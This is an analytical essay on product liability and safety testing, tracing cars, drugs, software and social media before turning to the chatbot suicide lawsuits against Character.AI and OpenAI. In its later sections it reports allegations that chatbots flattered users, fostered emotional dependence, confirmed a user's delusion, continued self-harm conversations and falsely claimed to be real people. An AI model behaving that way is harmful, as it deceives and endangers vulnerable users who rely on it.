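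Graham then examined five safety problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford's transmissions, the roll bar on a Jeep, seat belts and airbags, and all-terrain vehicles. He concluded that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, because regulators or worries about reputation would eventually have led to them. Ford, for example, changed the fuel tanks of older Pintos that the new federal standard did not cover, although at the time a court might have taken this as an admission of guilt. But Graham also concluded that liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes sped them up.

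Graham found that liability was never necessary but usually contributed. Polinsky and Shavell emphasize the first point, and Goldberg and Zipursky emphasize the second. The finding about speed matters most for the history of testing, but Graham's regression cannot give a number of years.

Goldberg and Zipursky's main objection is that none of these studies compares having liability with having none. Companies were already liable for negligence throughout the period, so the studies measure only whether the move to strict liability made a further difference. This is a good objection to the work on aircraft and vaccines, but it applies less well to Graham's regression. Before the late 1960s many courts recognized no duty to design cars for crashes, and Gibson based the new duty on ordinary negligence. Graham was therefore studying something close to the introduction of liability for one kind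 of harm. His measure was crude, though, because the number of reported cases is a poor guide to how much companies paid or expected to pay.

Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce each other. A lawsuit may uncover documents that make the news, and the coverage may then prompt a regulator to act. Crediting the regulator with the whole improvement would overlook the lawsuit's part in it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can happen. It did not happen with the elixir, however, where doctors' reports to the American Medical Association exposed the deaths within weeks.

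Other studies look at innovation. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi describes his work with Michael Moore, which compared companies' liability costs, as a share of sales, with their research and development spending and their new products. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products. At very high levels the relationship reversed, probably because companies found it safer to withdraw a product or never launch it. Viscusi concludes that very high liability has done harm. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) is more reassuring. It cites the same kind of result against the claim that lawsuits stifle research, and notes that companies may respond to higher expected liability by spending more on safety. However, research spending is only a loose guide to testing, and Viscusi warns that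 cause and effect are hard to separate here.

Garber's *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (1993) found that liability encouraged investment in safer device designs but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally thought beneficial. Losing such products can lead to deaths. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that American states' limits on tort suits prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They argue that liability raises the price of goods and services that keep people safe, so people use less of them.

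Viscusi also has experimental evidence that juries punish companies for studying risks. He told mock jurors that a company had rejected a safer design after comparing its costs and benefits using NHTSA's procedure and figure for the value of a life, and they still awarded punitive damages. In a real case, a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a minivan door latch. The company had calculated that a better latch would cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents a vehicle, and had decided against it.

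The evidence supports the modest claim that liability made some companies pay more attention to safety and led to some improvements sooner. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) calls the American system "haphazard" as a deterrent, which is consistent with the worries officials expressed in the RAND interviews and with the absence of any clear effect on accident rates. None of these studies measured safety testing itself.

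### The delays compared

In each industry in the table below, a statute led to routine testing before liability did, so the table does not show how long liability alone takes. For drugs, 86 years passed between the 1852 ruling on mislabeled poison and the 1938 act, and nobody knows how much longer the industry would have taken without the act. We can reasonably treat such a gap as a minimum, but liability was much weaker in 1852 or 1916 than it became after the 1960s, so an industry that started under the later rules might have moved faster.

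The evidence from cars is harder to interpret because the duty to design for crashes and the first federal crash standards both date from 1968, so liability for crash design never operated without federal standards. The history of cars does show how long courts can take to recognize a duty, in this case 60 years from the launch of the Ford Model T.

Some dates are approximate, especially those for drugs and household products, which had no single launch date. "Systematic" testing means testing across an industry or a whole class of products. General Motors' early crash tests are listed for comparison.

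| Industry | Mass sale | First known serious harm | First effective liability rule | First systematic testing | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1908 (Ford Model T) | 1899 (first recorded American death) | 1916 for faulty parts; 1968 for crash design | 1968 (voluntary at General Motors from 1934) | Public alarm over traffic deaths and the 1966 safety act |
| Drugs | 1800s | 1852 or earlier | 1852 for mislabeled poisons | 1938 for safety; 1962 for effectiveness | The elixir deaths and the 1938 act; thalidomide and the 1962 amendments |
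| Household products | By the early 1900s | 1914 or earlier | 1916 for negligence; 1963 for strict liability | After 1972 for products with a federal standard; after 2008 by outside laboratories for children's products | National injury estimates and the 1972 act; the 2007 toy recalls and the 2008 law |

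## Why has liability pressed so weakly on software makers, and does that pattern hold for AI?

American software makers have rarely paid damages for defects, although nearly all of them knowingly sell programs that contain some. Most software also has no federal safety statute, unlike cars and drugs. If courts treated AI models like other software, lawsuits would probably have done almost nothing to make developers test them. But the rules that defeat claims over accounting programs may not defeat claims over chatbots.

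### How claims against software makers fail

Most software failures cause financial loss but no injury, and the economic loss rule usually blocks tort claims over them. Under this rule, someone who has lost only money generally cannot recover it in tort and has to rely on a contract. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well in the wrong place and blamed a bug in software its geological contractor had used. A Texas appeals court rejected the company's negligence claim against the software's maker because the company had lost only money and had no contract with the maker.

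When a customer does have a contract with the software maker, the license typically disclaims most of the maker's liability. The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington's supreme court still enforced the license in 2000, limiting Mortenson's damages to the price of the software. License terms protect software makers much less when someone is hurt. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, and a license does not bind people who never agreed to it.

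Strict product liability requires a product, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one. They have often treated it as a service or as information. In the leading case on information, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten what they picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy, which in effect meant no duty to test. The court suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. But in 2020 another federal appeals court refused to treat a risk-scoring algorithm as a product. New Jersey judges had used the algorithm when deciding whom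 to release before trial, and the plaintiff's son was murdered, allegedly by a man they had released.

Causation is hard to establish because a bug may leave no trace once the machine restarts, and because the harm often depends on somebody's decision. In 1997 a 14-year-old shot and killed three girls at his high school in Kentucky, and their parents sued companies including the makers of video games he had played. The appeals court in *James v. Meow Media* (2002) held that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting, and that even if they had owed the girls a duty of care, the boy's deliberate crime would have broken the chain of causation. The same reasoning could protect an AI developer from liability for a suicide or a terrorist attack, since each involves a deliberate act by someone else.

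Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick sued Grindr, arguing that the app was defective because it lacked features to stop impersonation. He lost on appeal in 2019 because the court thought his claims still rested on the former boyfriend's messages. A chatbot's developer has a weaker case for this immunity, since its own model composes the answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI.

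### Therac-25 and Toyota

The best-known cases in which software makers did pay involve machines that hurt people. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. Earlier models had physical locks that kept the beam from firing at the wrong setting, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. If an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds, the machine could fire at full power without the parts that normally spread and weaken the beam. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the company's safety analysis had left out programming errors. Patients and their families sued, and the company settled. But the pressure over testing came from the FDA, after its reviewers noticed that the company seemed to have no software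 test plan.

Toyota's case came closer to a verdict on software itself. Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Camry accelerated and she could not stop it. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The federal road safety agency asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause of such accidents, and in 2011 they reported finding none. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, spent many months reading Toyota's code in a guarded room. He told the jury that a memory fault could stop the program that controlled the throttle and that the backup systems might not catch it.

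Barr could not show that this had happened in Bookout's car. The jury relied on his account of what could go wrong and on other evidence, such as long skid marks showing that she had braked. In October 2013 it awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and soon began negotiating over hundreds of similar claims.

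The plaintiffs in the Therac-25 and Camry cases had suffered bodily injury, so the economic loss rule did not bar their claims, and they had signed no license waiving their rights. Bodily injury cannot be the whole explanation, because the mushroom hunters were badly injured too and still lost. The Therac-25 and the Camry were also physical machines, so nobody had to decide whether the software inside them was a product.

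### Microsoft's security program

Software companies test a great deal anyway. The usual explanation is that customers demand it, and Microsoft's security program mostly bears this out.

In July and September 2001, two self-copying programs called Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to start looking for alternatives immediately. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The Windows division then stopped work on features for about two months while some 8,500 people took training, reviewed old code and tested it for weaknesses. More attacks followed in 2003. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for products at meaningful risk of attack. Those products had to go through threat analysis, security testing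 and a final review before release.

No judgment or settlement led Microsoft to start its security program. Its licenses disclaimed liability, and the losses were largely financial. A Los Angeles woman filed a proposed class action over insecure software in October 2003, 21 months after the program began. But earlier in the month of Gates's memo, a National Academies panel had suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors liable for security breaches. The Federal Trade Commission had also received complaints in 2001 about Passport, Microsoft's online sign-in service. In August 2002 it obtained an order that required a security program for Passport and regular outside audits but did not cover Windows.

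The security company CrowdStrike reacted similarly after one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Within a week, before any court had considered a claim against the company, it promised to test such updates more thoroughly and release them in stages.

These companies' customers suffered the failures themselves and could switch suppliers. A bank whose chatbot keeps inventing account balances is in the same position, so commercial pressure would probably have produced plenty of reliability testing for AI. That pressure would have done less to protect a lonely teenager who likes the chatbot that is harming him. Even with powerful customers, Microsoft took about five years to make security testing compulsory after Melissa, an email virus, spread worldwide in March 1999.

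### Suits over the design of social media

Plaintiffs began to get around Section 230 by suing over what companies had built rather than what users had posted. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in a car that had reached 123 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them sued, saying the filter had encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company, because the claim concerned how it had designed Snapchat.

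Hundreds of suits against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap took the same approach. Minors, parents, school districts and states attacked features such as endless scrolling, push notifications and missing parental controls (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, *USA Trends and Developments*, 2026). The companies replied that their platforms were services, not products. Courts have compared each feature with things that product law already covers, such as safety mechanisms and default settings, instead of classifying the whole platform. Ulmer and colleagues, who practice at a law firm, point out that even a company that eventually wins may first have to disclose its internal testing and risk assessments.

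Thirty-three states jointly sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, and others sued separately. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Less than ten days later, on August 26, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. Meta guaranteed $12 billion and would pay about $5 billion more if competitors accept similar obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). With a separate Texas agreement, the potential total is about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

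Sums of this size show that software with no physical machine attached can now create serious liability. The settlement's terms have less to do with testing. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists a two-hour default daily limit for users under 18, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours. Meta must also learn to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy, which it can hardly do without measuring its error rates. An independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The arrangement is mostly inspection of a product already in use, and confidential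 reports do little to raise the standard for other companies.

The settlement money that depends on competitors may do more to spread the new rules. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which will receive $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle. A company that has to restrict its product loses less business if its competitors must do the same, so the first defendant to settle has a reason to help the authorities pursue the rest. An AI developer that had to delay its models for testing would have the same reason to help the authorities pursue its competitors.

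It is unclear how much of this a court could have ordered. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers are concerned the concessions would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, credits pending California legislation as well as damaging trial evidence. As with cars, it is hard to separate the effect of liability from the prospect of legislation.

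### The European directive

The European Union has removed several of the same barriers through Directive 2024/2853, its revised product liability law, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as part of a general update for digital products. It would therefore probably have existed without the AI safety concerns that led to voluntary testing, so it belongs in the counterfactual.

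The directive's preamble, as reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and names AI systems as an example. But it also states that information is not a product, so the mushroom problem remains. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is only information, while the patient would blame the software that generated it.

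Under the EU's new product liability directive, people can recover for psychological harm and lost data as well as physical damage (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise while they still control the product, for example because they failed to supply a security update. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money an AI agent loses for its users (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

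The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* explains that a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, which leaves companies in continental Europe less protected than before against demands for their test reports. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that in many member states disclosure may include communications with in-house lawyers. The American tactic of running sensitive tests through a company's lawyers to keep the results confidential may therefore fail in Europe.

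Most countries that have drafted laws are keeping the development risk defense, which excuses a manufacturer that can prove no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that missed a defect only because it didn't look can't use this defense. Finland plans to keep excluding it, so a company there could owe damages for a defect that no test would have found.

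The directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, a day earlier than the original text said (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Each country must pass its own law to implement the directive, and until it does, people there generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. By about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, to take effect on December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Several other countries will probably miss the deadline.

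The Commission had also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability act that covers testing. Her center-right opponents thought the AI Act was enough.

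### Which comparison fits a chatbot?

Chatbots resemble ordinary software in how people get them. A user accepts a license, reaches the program over the internet and often pays nothing. The output is words, like the contents of the mushroom book. But in court, a chatbot that injures its user is closer to a defective power tool than to an accounting program. When a chatbot encourages a suicide, the loss is not merely financial, and the company's own system wrote the words. There is also usually a record of them, and Bookout had no such record. American courts have started to accept that a chatbot app can be a product, as a federal court in Florida did in May 2025. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 chose their examples accordingly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these were mainly physical harms, or conduct that could lead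 to them.

However, a developer can change a chatbot overnight, as it can ordinary software, whereas General Motors could not add side rails to station wagons it had already sold. If repairs are cheap and waiting is expensive, a developer that fears lawsuits may prefer to release the model, watch for trouble and correct it, which would reduce its liability without much testing beforehand. The new European duty to keep products safe after sale also encourages this. Watching and correcting does little to prevent a first death, but the company may still find it cheaper than a long delay.

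The choice of comparison can be put into rough numbers. Let *p*ₛ be the chance, judging from ordinary software, that the threat of damages leads most leading developers to run consumer-harm tests before release within ten years of a chatbot's mass launch. Let *p*ₕ be the same chance judging from physical products, and let *w* be the weight on physical products. The combined chance is then

*P* = *w* × *p*ₕ + (1 − *w*) × *p*ₛ

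Setting *p*ₛ at 5% seems generous, because no American court has pushed the software industry as a whole into testing. The 50% for *p*ₕ is little more than a guess. Statutes came first in the older industries, but John Graham's work on cars suggests that liability usually helped, and courts accept design claims much more readily now than in 1966. With a weight of 60% on physical products, *P* is 32%. The forecast would be 5% using only ordinary software and 50% using only physical products, so the choice of comparison can change it tenfold. The chatbot lawsuits are the best evidence for adjusting the forecast.

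Social media is the closest single precedent, since it is also free, remote, constantly updated software that may harm young users' minds. It suggests that the chance of liability changing how companies treat their users is well above 5%. It gives less reason to expect that liability would lead companies to test before release, given what the states obtained from Meta.

For dangerous capability evaluations, it matters much less whether AI is compared to software or to physical products. A cyberattack that a model helped carry out might cause only financial losses, and the economic loss rule limits tort claims for those. A biological attack would cause terrible injuries, but through a criminal's deliberate act, as in the Kentucky shooting. Car makers, drug companies and toy makers faced claims from people who had already been hurt, and their history includes no clear case of a company testing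 for an unprecedented kind of disaster because it feared a lawsuit.

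## What do the chatbot death and self-harm lawsuits claim, and how far have they got?

Families who sue over chatbot deaths mostly bring ordinary product claims. They say the developer designed the chatbot badly, gave no adequate warning and was careless. One federal judge has let such claims go ahead. As of early December 2026, no jury is known to have reached a verdict in any of these cases, and no trial date is known for the largest group of them.

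Neither family in the two leading cases brings a separate claim for failure to test. As in the older product cases, poor testing matters as evidence that the design was defective or the company was careless.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company after leaving Google. In 2021, Google had refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot model they had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies. Until August 2024, Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and up.

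Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and his parents noticed that he was becoming withdrawn. They took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, moments after last messaging one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024.

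The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim. Conway's May 21, 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

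Conway held that the app is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app itself, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about the characters' sexual remarks and comments about suicide, which are expression. But she also objected that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. She drew on a 2022 Florida trial court decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

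The Lyft comparison is imperfect because an app can distract a driver regardless of what it displays, whereas Character.AI's characters could have harmed Sewell only through what they said to him. A developer's training shapes everything a chatbot says, so a plaintiff could present almost any harmful answer as the result of a design choice. Conway did not have to decide how far that argument extends.

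Garcia's negligence claim required a duty of care. Florida courts usually impose a duty to prevent suicide only on defendants that had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk must take precautions against it. The defendants allegedly created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. Because a company can hardly reduce risks it has not looked for, this is the closest the decision comes to requiring pre-release testing.

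Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, both as the alleged supplier of a component and for allegedly aiding Character Technologies. The second claim requires actual knowledge that the product was defective. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers its models posed to users, and Conway thought this enough to infer that Google knew. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the court could not yet consider any evidence of what Google had done about those dangers after 2021. Google's alleged fault was that it went on to help the app's makers despite the research, though the ruling may seem to favor companies that avoid studying such dangers.

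Most of the other claims survived too. For example, Garcia could proceed under Florida's deceptive practices law because many characters allegedly insisted they were real people. But Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at this point, and in July 2025 Conway refused permission to seek an early appeal. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others, brought by families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Conway's ruling does not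 bind other judges, and because of the settlement an appeals court will probably never review it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Within a few months he was telling it about his distress and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on August 26.

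The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over its lack of warnings. Two more allege negligence on the same two points. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to order a company to change its practices. The sixth, for wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss, and the seventh, a survival action, covers what Adam could have claimed if he had lived. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

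The parents' design claims concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and the parents say the company cut its testing short. They also allege that OpenAI built the model to make users emotionally dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering and agreeing with them, and keeping conversations going.

They also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard. In 2022, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, it replaced this with an instruction to give such users space to feel heard, never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen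 chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

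Against the point about referrals, the parents allege that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, according to their filing as reported by Fortune (2025). That figure and the number of referrals may well both be right, which would mean that the software repeatedly detected the danger and suggested help but let the conversation continue. A jury would have to decide whether that response was enough.

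OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer, which quotes the filing, found it hard to believe that OpenAI would make this argument. Unforeseeable misuse is a normal defense, but it is weak here because OpenAI evidently foresaw this use when it wrote a rule against it.

### The other lawsuits

The two organizations that represented Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. Four concern users who died, and the other three are by living users who blame ChatGPT for psychological harm.

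On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped those seven cases with *Raine* and four others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Coordination puts the cases before one judge, who can manage the evidence and decide common legal questions once, but each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and belonged together. He paused them until a judge could take over and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

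In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. On October 16, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two by users who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. It expected all three to join the coordinated cases.

Two suits involve a victim who was not the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate's case is among the 12 that Murphy grouped, while his is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause his estate's case because of hers in state court.

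Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he thought the two cases were different enough to run side by side, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that led to Soelberg's suicide. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was at fault for either death.

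Two suits from 2026 concern medical advice. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year accused ChatGPT of in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These plaintiffs do not have to show that a chatbot caused a suicide, but they are complaining of wrong information, much as the mushroom hunters did about their encyclopedia.

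The broadest claim concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A federal complaint on behalf of one victim has eight counts, including negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who hands a dangerous object, such as a car or a gun, to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and was not legally obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him.

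Conway's ruling is therefore still the main judicial decision on whether claims of this kind can succeed. The known rulings against OpenAI in the suicide and murder cases are about where and how the cases will proceed. Garcia won the right to continue her case less than 15 months after her son's death, much faster than Erling Larsen, who waited four years after his crash for a court to let him go to trial against General Motors. But Larsen's ruling came from an appeals court, so other courts gave it much more weight.

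### Is a chatbot a product?

A developer can defeat the strict liability claims by showing that its chatbot is a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's best argument is that any harm to users came from words, which courts rarely treat as products. Each conversation is also different and depends heavily on what the user types, so it resembles a consultation more than a mass-produced item. A California court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product.

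The plaintiffs reply that millions of people get the same model, with the same memory, tendency to flatter and lack of age checks, and that the company alone chose these features and can change them. In the social media litigation in Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl wrote that a feature such as endless scrolling can itself create liability, even if it led the user to harmful content (Claims Journal, 2025).

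National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that if a court accepts OpenAI's description, that would be "dispositive", meaning it would decide the litigation. That is probably too strong. The Raines also claim negligence, and Conway's reasons for finding a duty of care did not depend on the app being a product. But the court in the Facebook case dismissed a negligence claim on exactly this ground, so a plaintiff can't count on negligence as a fallback.

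Conway's decision justifies putting somewhat more weight on physical products as the right comparison for chatbots. Increasing that weight from 60% to 70% would raise the earlier forecast for consumer-harm testing from 32% to 36.5%. A much larger change isn't justified, because this was a single ruling by a trial judge in a case that then settled.

### Was there a safer design?

Unlike Massachusetts, California does not always require proof of a safer design. Since 1978, its courts have allowed a jury to find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If the jury weighs risks against benefits instead, the manufacturer has to justify its design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury. Even so, an obvious safer alternative makes a case much easier to win.

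The Raines can point to OpenAI's own earlier rule. If ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm from 2022 to 2024, refusing was evidently feasible and cost little enough for OpenAI to offer the service that way. This is stronger evidence than the side rails on a competitor's car that Roy Evans's widow relied on against General Motors, because the refusal rule, if it was safer, was OpenAI's own.

OpenAI can reply that refusal may not be safer. A person in crisis who is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and have nobody else to talk to, while a chatbot that keeps talking can keep suggesting help. Some clinicians would probably agree. A rule that ends such conversations could prevent some deaths but contribute to others, and the lawsuits reveal only the deaths that happened under the rule OpenAI chose.

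Another objection, this one technical, is that the usual analysis of safer designs may not fit generative models, as the National Law Review article on the coordinated cases suggests. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the line of code that produced a harmful result and show how to rewrite it. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model chooses one word over another.

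This objection is less serious than it sounds, because a plaintiff does not need to know why a model gives dangerous answers to show that a different version gives fewer of them. An expert could run the same set of long conversations through GPT-4o under the old and new instructions and have clinicians rate the answers. OpenAI could have made the same comparison before release. The opacity of these models arguably increases the need for testing, because if nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading its code, a careful company has to observe it.

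### Can a chatbot cause a suicide?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions mainly for defendants who had custody of the person or whose wrongdoing caused the state of mind that led to the death. Calvert (2026) notes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that many factors influence suicides, so courts will have to decide causation case by case.

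OpenAI can make this argument well in *Raine*. Adam told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. Many teenagers with such thoughts confide in a diary or a friend, and some of them die by suicide. A jury can't observe what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT, and a transcript records only what he typed, which may not include everything that troubled him.

The parents do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. Under California law, the defect has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several such factors. A product that is dangerous to people who are already vulnerable is still dangerous, and their vulnerability makes the harm more foreseeable. The makers of the video games in the Kentucky school shooting case knew nothing about the boy who played them, whereas OpenAI's systems were classifying Adam's messages as he wrote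 them.

Statistics might help either side. Courts that deal with toxic chemicals often ask whether exposure at least doubled a person's risk of the disease. If *R* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among otherwise similar people who were not exposed, then, on simple assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is

*C* = 1 − 1/*R*

An *R* of 1.5 gives 33%, which is too low to win a civil case on its own, while an *R* of 3 gives 67%, which is high enough. Chatbots have no established value of *R*, and estimating one would be hard because people who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Juries will therefore rely on the transcripts, which can be powerful evidence but come only from cases that ended badly.

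Claims over missing warnings raise the different causal question of whether a warning would have changed anything. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this for the time being. Under Florida law, such a claim fails if the person did not read the existing warnings or already knew the risk. A parent would probably not have learned much about emotional dependence from a general notice that chatbots make mistakes.

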